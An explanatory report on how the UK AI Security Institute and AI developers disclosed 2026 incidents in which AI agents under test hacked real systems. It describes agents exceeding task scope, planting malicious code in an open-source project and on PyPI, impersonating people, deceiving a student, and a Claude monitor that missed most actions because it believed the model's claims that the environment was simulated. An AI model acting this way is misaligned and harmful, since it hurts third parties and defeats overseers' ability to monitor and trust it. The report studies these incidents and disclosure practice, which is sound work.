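# How government evaluators and AI developers disclose the same safety incident

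## Who tests AI models, who builds them, and what each can disclose

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Several governments now run bodies that test those models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Occasionally a test does damage, or nearly does, because the model acts on real people or computer systems outside its task. The government body that ran the test and the company that built the model then both have an incident to explain. Each has evidence the other lacks and its own reasons to stress some facts over others.

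In July 2026, AI agents working on a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by itself, running commands and using the internet. The incident was one of several that year. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public knows about these incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the firms those companies' agents breached, and government evaluators. The practical problem is how to let a company correct mistakes and disagree in public without letting it decide what the government's testers find or when they publish.

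### What a government evaluator does

AISI dates from November 2023. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Private testers such as METR do similar work, usually on terms they negotiate with each developer.

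Most of this testing measures what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice*, calls such a test a capability evaluation and distinguishes it from a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The distinction matters after an incident. If a model does something alarming during a hacking exercise, the testers learn that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is, because the exercise was designed to measure skill, not propensity.

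Capability tests also need what the guide calls elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities so that the test does not underestimate them. A commercial model normally comes with a cyber classifier, a filter that blocks hacking-related use. If the model fails to break into a practice network with the filter on, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filter stopped it. For this reason, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and AISI, as what it calls a "trusted testing partner", can disable the filters itself. In the July exercise, AISI also gave the agents open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it too.

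Developers benefit from outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the company's own results, trying different methods on the same question, and supplying expertise the company lacks. The last applies especially to classified subjects, where a developer may have neither the data nor the specialists. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a similar exchange, in which government learns about the risks and the developer gets help strengthening its systems.

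The drawback is that any incident will involve a model no customer can buy, in a setting no customer would encounter. If the developer points this out, the evaluator can reply that nobody would have seen the behaviour otherwise, and both statements would be true.

### A voluntary arrangement

AISI is not a regulator, and no British law obliges a developer to take part. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a developer that cooperates only by choice may still keep a new model from testers until it is released, say nothing about an incident, or change nothing when the government's safety assessment differs from its own. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that, two weeks before the July incident, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had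 called for a regulator with power to compel access.

Evaluators can lose access quickly, as happened the following autumn. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in early September to submit its latest model to AISI. A second refusal followed later that month, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI might hold back too. The choice was only partly the companies' own, because the White House wanted an American review before AISI tested the new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "they're American companies". By 11 October the US administration had dropped its objection, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*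 (2026).

So AISI can lose access because of a dispute in which it has no part. British ministers have kept open the possibility of legislation, and Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". But at the end of November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government was still only asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation.

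### Who holds which evidence

The evaluator knows what happened during the test because it has the transcripts (the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool results in each run), the instructions it gave, the settings it chose, and network records. The network records can be unexpectedly important. AISI's staff discovered the July incident because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and they checked the transcripts afterward.

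The developer knows more about the model than an outside evaluator typically does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists the non-public material an auditor would need, including model internals, training processes and governance records. An evaluator who has access to a model for a few weeks typically sees little of this. After an incident, the developer can also look for the same behaviour among its other users and in its internal tests.

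Third parties hold some evidence that neither the evaluator nor the developer has. For example, if an agent opens accounts on a public website and contacts people, the website's owner has the account records and the people contacted have the messages.

The evaluator can therefore say which commands the model ran and when, but the developer is mostly the one to answer whether training encouraged the behaviour and whether it has occurred elsewhere. AISI's *Incident Report* on the July events says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". AISI could not have established this from its own logs.

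The hardest question is whether the model treated its surroundings as real or as part of an exercise, and answering it takes both the evaluator and the developer. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and whether the model had it changes how one interprets the whole incident. The transcript gives clues because it contains the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning does not fully show what drives the model's behaviour. The further checks (examining internal activity or rerunning the scenario with variations) require access to the model. AISI's first report left the question open.

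### Why the two sides would tell it differently

A developer has a product to sell, and an incident involving its model can put off customers, investors and regulators. The stakes have grown for Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed a set of unintended actions by its own models. Developers also have legitimate reasons for caution, since a careless report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers what to do.

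Evaluators also have a stake in how an incident is described. An incident in a government test is partly the government's fault, and AISI's report lists several mistakes AISI made, including task prompts that wrongly implied the exercise had no legitimate solution and the lack of any monitoring designed to watch the runs live. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its work until the end of September, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). Evaluators depend on their reputation, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes how private ones have already been attacked for their ties to the effective altruism movement.

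The developer and the evaluator can be expected to disagree about causes. An incident like the one in July has at least two, the model's tendencies, for which the developer is responsible, and the test's design, for which the evaluator is responsible. The developer benefits if the incident is blamed on a badly built test, and the evaluator benefits if it is blamed on a dangerous model. A dangerous model also shows why the evaluator should exist.

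On the other hand, the evaluator needs access to the developer's next model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an operating model that revolves around early access and relies on developers' goodwill. Even if no one makes a threat, staff who hope to test a company's next release will think about that when they word their report. An evaluator could therefore err in either direction, and readers of the finished report can't easily tell which pressure influenced it.

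### Five ways to tell the public

An incident can reach the public in five basic forms.

1. The developer reports alone. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. This is useful and fast, but the company decides how, when and what to report, which is the complaint of Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.
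2. The evaluator reports alone, as AISI did in its own account of July. The developer has no hold over the text, and no place in it either. The evaluator can also stay silent. When an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access, the reply in Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested.
3. The evaluator reports and prints the developer's comments as an appendix. The evaluator need not accept them. Aircraft accident investigation has long experience with versions of this.
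4. Both publish parallel reports: separate texts, written independently and released together.
5. Both sign a joint report.

A recent example of parallel reports comes from outside government. In October 2026, agents being tested at an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The two organisations published their own accounts on the same day. Trajectory's included its own lapses, such as a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) attributes this candour to each side's certainty that the other would publish. That is plausible, but it is one commentator's reading of one case, and neither the tester nor its accidental target had built the model.

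A joint report is probably the most authoritative of the five on points where the parties actually agree. But both must accept every sentence, so anything they dispute is either left out or worded vaguely enough for both to sign, and the reader never learns that they disagreed.

### Independence and a fair say

In any of these forms, the evaluator should be independent and the developer should get a fair hearing. "Independent" and "fair hearing" are both vague, so it helps to break each into parts.

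An evaluator is independent to the extent that it holds four powers:

- It chooses the question. A tester who may only check the developer's own claims, by the developer's own methods, can miss whatever the developer didn't think of.
- It sees the evidence, including evidence that the developer would rather keep.
- It fixes the wording of its findings.
- It fixes the date of publication.

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not others. AISI could set its own hacking exercise and still depend on the company for the model. Outside government, evaluators' independence is currently weak in most of these ways. Brundage and colleagues write that when assessments involve non-public information, developers can substantially influence "the timing, scope, and publication" of the work.

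To have a fair say, the developer needs three rights. The first is to learn of a finding before the public does, with time to look into it. The second is to require the evaluator to correct factual errors in the draft, such as the wrong model version or number of runs. The third is to publish its objection next to the finding, in its own words. Brundage and colleagues want much the same balance for audits, with structured opportunities for companies to correct factual errors but no undue influence on conclusions.

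The powers and the rights are compatible on paper, but pre-publication review, when the developer reads a draft, creates a difficulty. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer is correcting facts, asking for the removal of sensitive details, or approving the draft.

In an invented case, a government evaluator runs a model 50 times and drafts this finding: "In four of 50 runs the model deceived an employee of a real company to obtain a password." The evaluator sends the draft to the developer two weeks before publication, and the developer sends back three comments.

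The first is that two of the four runs are the same run, logged twice. The evaluator confirms this, so the finding becomes three of 49 runs.

Second, the developer says "deceived" is a factual error because the model was not trying to deceive anyone real. In its written reasoning, the model called the employee "part of the exercise". The developer proposes "sent inaccurate messages in an apparent simulation" instead. It says its own analysis of the model's internals supports this, but it can't share that analysis.

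The third is that this analysis will take six more weeks, and that publishing a disputed fact before then would be irresponsible. The developer's next model goes on sale in five weeks, a week before the analysis is due to finish.

All three requests are polite, and the second may be right. But an evaluator that grants them all lets the developer decide the wording and date of the disclosure, even though the developer never had a formal veto or asked for one.

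How the evaluator handles each comment should depend on whether it can check it. It could verify the duplicate run from its own logs. It can also consider the phrase "part of the exercise" and might decide that "deceived" is too strong. It cannot assess an analysis it has not seen, so until the developer shares that analysis, the claim should be published as a disagreement and the date should not change. The drawback is that the evaluator may turn out to be wrong, and "deceived" will be repeated much more widely than the objection next to it. The rule also works only if the evaluator decides which comments count as corrections, because otherwise the developer can call any sentence it dislikes an error.

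## Three accounts of the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI designed the July exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated company network in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data called a flag. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. In 10 of those runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the scope its testers intended. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

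In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a real open-source project for a way into the simulated network. The project, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to, had nothing to do with AISI. The agent submitted a change containing hidden malicious code, used fake identities to vouch for it, and wrote to real developers under false names. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent argued with him, and the maintainer rejected the change. One agent also left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and later agents found and used them.

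### Who learned of it, and when

- **25 July:** The evaluation began, and the unsanctioned actions fell between this date and 28 July.
- **28 July:** AISI's security monitoring raised an alert about data sent through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The same day it briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.
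- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed three separate incidents from another tester's environment.
- **3 August:** AISI told OpenAI. The date comes from OpenAI (2026), not from AISI.
- **4 August:** AISI published a blog post and a 35-page technical report. OpenAI published its own post, and Anthropic gave reporters a statement.
- **31 August:** Anthropic published a longer account.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) gives the start date as 26 July, a day later than AISI and OpenAI do, but the difference matters little.

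OpenAI therefore had about a day's warning, which came six days after AISI found the problem. It is unclear when Anthropic heard, because neither AISI's post nor Anthropic's post of 31 August gives a date. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on the technical report, lists both companies among the parties AISI contacted, also without dates. In a comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), a reader summarising the technical report wrote that AISI brought in the developers "promptly". That is hard to reconcile with the date OpenAI heard, unless Anthropic heard much earlier. It may have, since Mythos 5 took nearly all the actions.

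In their posts, neither company reported seeing a draft, and AISI did not report sending one. On the same day as AISI's post, OpenAI published details of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions that AISI had left out. OpenAI had probably received a full briefing or a copy of the technical report by then, but that would not mean it had a chance to comment.

A day's notice is enough time to write a statement but not to investigate. AISI's review covered more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. OpenAI credited almost every finding in its account to AISI and added no results from its own logs. The short notice left AISI in control of the wording and the date, but it also meant that the public learned very little on 4 August that only OpenAI could have known.

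### The August documents side by side

OpenAI's post covered both the AISI incident and an unrelated one at Irregular, a private testing firm. Anthropic's first response was much shorter. As quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the company called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" and mentioned its own investigation. Its fuller account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), came 27 days later and covered both the AISI incident and the 30 July incidents.

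| | AISI, 4 August | OpenAI, 4 August | Anthropic, 4 and 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, with a split by model | 19 events, two of them by its own model; no number of runs | No figures in the post |
| Causes, in order | The agent's persistence; a hard task, with a wrong prompt in some runs; open internet and no purpose-built monitoring; no instruction against using the internet this way or against social engineering | Test configurations and controls, combined with the models' advancing capabilities; later, citing AISI, the lack of rules on internet use | Statement: no cause in the quoted lines. Post: a failure of operational security; motivated reasoning; willingness to do harm for a narrow task; then the test set-up and flaws in training |
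| Instructions to the agents | No specific limits on internet use or social engineering; full prompt in the technical report | Attack three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag; some systems explicitly out of scope; no rules for the internet | No separate description of AISI's instructions |
| Names | Both developers, both models, GitHub and METR; not the people targeted | AISI and its own model; "another lab" for Anthropic | AISI and its own model; not OpenAI's part in the AISI test |
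| Harm | Attempts failed; no evidence of real-world harm; some limited effects | One set-up "did not work", with no evidence that an outside system used it | No statement on whether the AISI incident caused harm |
| Main omissions | The names of the other five models; when it told the developers | The wrong prompt; the attack on the open-source project | The attack on the open-source project; the deception of real people |

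### Differences of fact

The three organisations barely contradict one another, but their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks because OpenAI took its facts from AISI and Anthropic supplied few of its own. Reuters (2026) provided independent confirmation on 20 August, when it identified the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Its reporters checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

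AISI wrote in its summary that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve the malicious code", but Demir's account shows that he caught it and the maintainer refused it. AISI evidently knew this, because further down it credited a member of the public with testing the suspicious code, so the summary was probably condensed carelessly. The difference still affects how safe the episode looks, because a maintainer is supposed to check incoming code, whereas Demir was there to improve his portfolio after more than 20 failed internship applications. He told Reuters that the replies from the agent's two accounts "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

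The accounts differ more on who can use these models. AISI reassured readers that the models, configured as in the test, are "not commercially available". But *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic sells Mythos 5 to a restricted group for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that the Mythos 5 its partners use "likewise runs without cyber safeguards". AISI's sentence may be defensible if "commercially available" means on sale to anyone, or if the test configuration differed in some further way. Readers would still conclude that only testers could run the model like this, when apparently some customers could too.

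Anthropic's post also has a confusing passage. Anthropic argued that the test set-up contributed to the models' behaviour because Claude "was explicitly told that it had no internet access". That fits the 30 July incidents, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, as Anthropic acknowledged at the top of the same post. Because Anthropic analysed all the incidents together as "these incidents", a reader could easily conclude that AISI had lied to the model about internet access. AISI did mislead the agents in some runs, but about whether the exercise had a legitimate solution.

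### What "17 against 2" can support

AISI did not present its count as a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, though readers could easily take it as one. The Hacker News cautioned that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate".

AISI published enough data to estimate roughly what share of each model's runs were affected. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%).

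These percentages are also uncertain because the runs were not independent. Agents picked up what earlier agents had left on GitHub. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's first action included reusing a credential that another lab's agent had left in public. Some runs also had the wrong prompt, and AISI's post does not break those down by model.

The count of actions also depends on where one stops and the next starts. OpenAI described a single "action" that included the borrowed credential, attempts to get around account and request limits, and new accounts with outside providers. The reader's summary under Schneier's post divides the worst Mythos 5 run into seven events, listing researching the maintainers and concealing the agent's identity separately. Dividing the activity differently would change the ratio. Mythos 5 probably behaved this way more often in this test, but the data are not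 enough to tell how much more often.

### Differences of emphasis

Each document lists the causes in an order that fits its publisher's incentives fairly well. AISI listed the agent's persistence first, then its own mistakes. OpenAI began with "testing configurations and controls", and its only mention of the models as a cause concerned their growing capabilities. It did not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol should have recognised that outside systems were off limits.

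AISI's blog post and technical report also seem to differ on the causes. The post lists four and leaves out the disabled filters, though it describes them elsewhere. Out-Law counted five possible factors in the technical report, including the disabled safeguards. SC Media's summary of the report puts internet access, disabled filters and missing live monitoring ahead of the wrong prompt. If these summaries are accurate, people who read only the post got an account that puts somewhat more weight on the model's role.

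AISI argued that the misconfigured prompt wasn't the only cause, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. This is good evidence, but it would be stronger if AISI's post included the number of agents that did so.

Anthropic's post is harder to classify. It listed "a failure of operational security" first, without saying whose, but then named two faults in Anthropic's own models, motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on) and recklessness. Anthropic also suspected that flawed training had contributed, because some training tasks had rewarded cheating.

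To test that suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the AISI incident, this model attacked simulated outside systems. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several publicly available Anthropic models did. An outside evaluator could not have run this experiment, because it requires Anthropic's own training environments. Anthropic did not say whether Mythos 5 was among the models it compared, so the result supports a general link between cheating in training and reckless behaviour but does not establish why Mythos 5 acted as it did at AISI.

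Anthropic was candid about the causes but wrote very little about the events. It said only that Mythos 5 "took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet", and did not mention the false identities or the messages to real people. The Record reported AISI's observation that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's earlier incidents had involved deceiving humans, so Anthropic left out what distinguished this incident.

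OpenAI's description of Anthropic as "another lab" matters less. OpenAI linked to AISI's post, where Anthropic's name appears near the top, so the phrase may just be a competitor's courtesy, even though it looks evasive. Anthropic did not mention that OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in AISI's test.

#### What the agents were told

AISI printed the exact prompt in an appendix to its technical report. Schneier, a security writer, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the exact prompts from their own incidents. He thought the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules, and compared them to a genie that grants a wish too literally. According to a commenter on his post, the instructions included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

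OpenAI added, however, that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. One could therefore argue that permission to attack three simulated environments never covered software belonging to a third party, whatever else the prompt left out. One could also argue that an agent with open internet access and orders to keep trying did roughly what its instructions encouraged. Because AISI published the prompt, readers can check both arguments against its wording instead of relying on either side's paraphrase.

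#### What counts as harm

In August, AISI wrote in its technical report that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". The quotation comes from Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced parts of the report on his blog. On 23 October, AISI (2026) dropped the qualification and wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". The change may be justified, since AISI had had eleven more weeks to look for harm.

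But the answer also depends on which effects one counts. A student spent part of his week arguing with an AI agent and doubting his own judgment, and GitHub had to help clean up. When Demir opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to a diagram Willison reproduced from the report. AISI called such consequences a "limited real-world effect". The AI Incident Database's editors applied a lower threshold to the same events and listed developers, maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed.

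### AISI as operator and investigator

AISI chose to allow internet access, wrote the prompt, ran the test, and then investigated what went wrong. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) wrongly identified a British government lab as the AI's developer. The AI Incident Database correctly lists AISI as the deployer and Anthropic and OpenAI as the developers.

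AISI criticised its own decisions in some detail rather than blaming only the model. Besides the faulty prompts and the lack of live monitoring, it admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access. It had also assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to respect limits, would leave real people alone without being told to.

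AISI's self-praise is less convincing. AISI called the agents' actions "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and twice described the exercise as a "controlled evaluation". Yet it was not looking for such behaviour and found it only because of the Tor alert. The agent in the worst run was active for about 34 hours. Demir, a student in Texas, challenged it in public before AISI switched it off, and it was still arguing with him after he had exposed its code. So although AISI found the problem through its own procedures, it wasn't the first to find it.

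AISI also relied on Anthropic for some of its evidence. The reasoning it quoted from Mythos 5 included summaries, which a smaller Anthropic model writes from the full text. The Record described the smaller model apparently refusing to continue at one point because the plan involved social engineering and account compromise. AISI took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. It is weak evidence, because it suggests that the plan looked like deception to another model but can't show whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real people or characters in an exercise. For AISI's later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning, and AISI and Anthropic had agreed who could see unredacted transcripts.

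#### Telling the people affected

AISI contacted GitHub before publishing. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users involved, and AISI contacted other affected parties. Demir was shocked when AISI told him his opponent had been an AI agent, because he had assumed anyone lying to him so plainly must be human. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service and suspended the fake accounts.

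AISI did not publicly name the people or the project. This protected the people's privacy but made the account hard to check until Reuters found Demir. AISI then referred Reuters to the report and declined further comment, and Anthropic did not respond.

The double role is most awkward on legal questions, because an honest organisation can investigate its own engineering mistakes reasonably well but can't credibly rule on its own legal liability. Trying to get malicious code onto strangers' computers may raise questions under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's anti-hacking law. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police and whether affected parties were considering legal action, but got no immediate answer.

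#### The planned outside review

AISI's main remedy was a review by METR, the private evaluator. On 4 August, AISI had not yet settled the review's scope. On 31 August, Anthropic announced plans for an independent METR review, and by November AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR. How well the review addresses the conflict of interest depends on what METR may examine. A review confined to Mythos 5's reasoning would test AISI's account of the model, which AISI had the least reason to get wrong. It would be more useful to examine AISI's own conduct, including who approved open internet access, when anyone last reconsidered it, and why nobody noticed the wrong prompt. AISI has also begun scanning about 40,000 past evaluation samples for similar behaviour, and an outsider could usefully check some of those.

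### Criticism and suspicion of publicity

Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without "any form of network sandboxing at all", and he found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. AISI's published defence was that such settings were realistic and common practice. These reasons justify some internet access but not unrestricted access, and AISI has since conceded the point by tightening its controls.

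"Entirely unsurprising" goes too far. Open access made the attack possible, but most agents that had it did not attack anyone. AISI recorded no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, and none by five of the seven models. Some readers of Schneier's post were angrier than Willison. One asked what gives these organisations the right to conduct cyberattacks on other people, and another thought talk of "runaway AI" helps large companies avoid responsibility for their products.

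Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding days were a marketing stunt to show off powerful new tools. The timing of the 4 August posts by AISI and OpenAI could add to this suspicion. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* noted that the posts, both unsigned, appeared on the day the White House met the leading companies to preview a framework for testing models.

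Neither AISI nor the two companies answered the charge directly in their August posts. The charge is unpersuasive in the case of the AISI incident. GitHub confirmed the misconduct, Reuters corroborated Demir's story, and AISI paused its riskiest tests for two months, which is a lot to give up for publicity. The publication date, one week after detection, can be explained without a White House meeting. Institutional self-interest could still have affected the tone, since AISI wrote of "a shift in the risk landscape" and of its own role in uncovering such things. But AISI also warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and couldn't say how likely they were elsewhere, a caveat that a publicity campaign would probably have left out.

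### What the developers asked for afterwards

Both companies responded by seeking more say over outside tests. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop. It also wanted clearer procedures for notifying it of incidents, after hearing nothing for six days.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. By default, tests should run in a sealed environment without internet access. Testers should confirm that each task is solvable, state in the prompt what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen. Nearly every practice corresponds to something that went wrong at AISI, though Anthropic did not say so explicitly.

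There is little to dispute on substance. AISI promised much the same in August, and by 1 October it had introduced tighter network controls, live monitoring and changes to how it designs tests, with the NCSC's support. Agreeing on test procedures and safeguards in advance is also sensible. Axios also quoted an unnamed source who said that the parties had not fully done so, and that this left them with different expectations.

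If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic now wants to work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a runaway agent. The two may disagree, and an evaluator that needs the developer's consent no longer fully chooses its own test. The developer could refuse for good safety reasons or because it expects an embarrassing result, and outsiders could not tell which. None of the August documents shows a developer changing AISI's findings or delaying their publication. But the incident gave both companies a defensible reason to ask for more influence over the next test.

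## How developers' first reports changed after further investigation

On 30 July 2026, five days before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models during other tests. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its main conclusion about the break-ins. Anthropic wrote both accounts, so comparing them shows how much a developer's first account can change even when no evaluator disputes it.

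The break-ins happened during hacking exercises that Irregular, the private testing firm, had built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they got into the systems of real organisations while looking for their flags.

### A report written in a week

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking two days after the disclosure and found all three incidents within another day. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

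- Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malware to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped once it recognised a real target.

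Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its test. Anthropic argued that the models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

### What Anthropic took back

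In September, Anthropic blamed the models much more in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now found recklessness and biased reasoning, which its August post had called motivated reasoning. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The best evidence for the change comes from the PyPI case. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions during the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of them. In its written reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as real. So the model could recognise the real internet when asked, but rarely did so during the task.

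Anthropic then edited the evidence and restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. With signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If an honest mistake had driven the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. However, a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped that route completely, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload instead. Mythos 5 apparently needed near certainty before it would stop, which is bad but different from not caring at all whether the target was real.

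Further investigation also weakened the encouraging finding about the research model. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its original restraint may have been luck. Anthropic had listed that restraint among its reasons for optimism, though it had warned in July that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

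In July, Anthropic reported that the Opus 4.7 incident involved stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In September, it added that the model had deleted a user account and that its behaviour depended on whether access appeared to be permitted. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, but further proof that the company was real made almost no difference.

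This partly supports a remedy Anthropic suggested in July, a prompt that clearly explains which systems are in scope. A reminder of the scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came right before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. These runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions, so an instruction at the start may not be enough.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, which no outside tester could have discovered from transcripts. One version's training included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

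Anthropic still believed, as it had in July, that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents and that the models had pursued only the task they had been given. In the revision, it still faulted Irregular and itself, but it also faulted the models.

### The fourth incident

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. That search had covered 141,006 runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

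According to Anthropic, this model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times. During the run, it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. An operational failure explains more of this incident than of the PyPI incident.

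Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. An automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The increase is so large partly because the first search covered only runs that Anthropic thought could have reached the internet, while the second deliberately included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking.

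The reviewer is a weakness of the wider search. Anthropic also tested one of its existing monitors, itself a Claude model, on the PyPI transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had trusted the same statements in July. With the written reasoning removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The wider search did find the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample for judging how many others it could have missed.

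### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic built simulated tests. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Another test used ordinary coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

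| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
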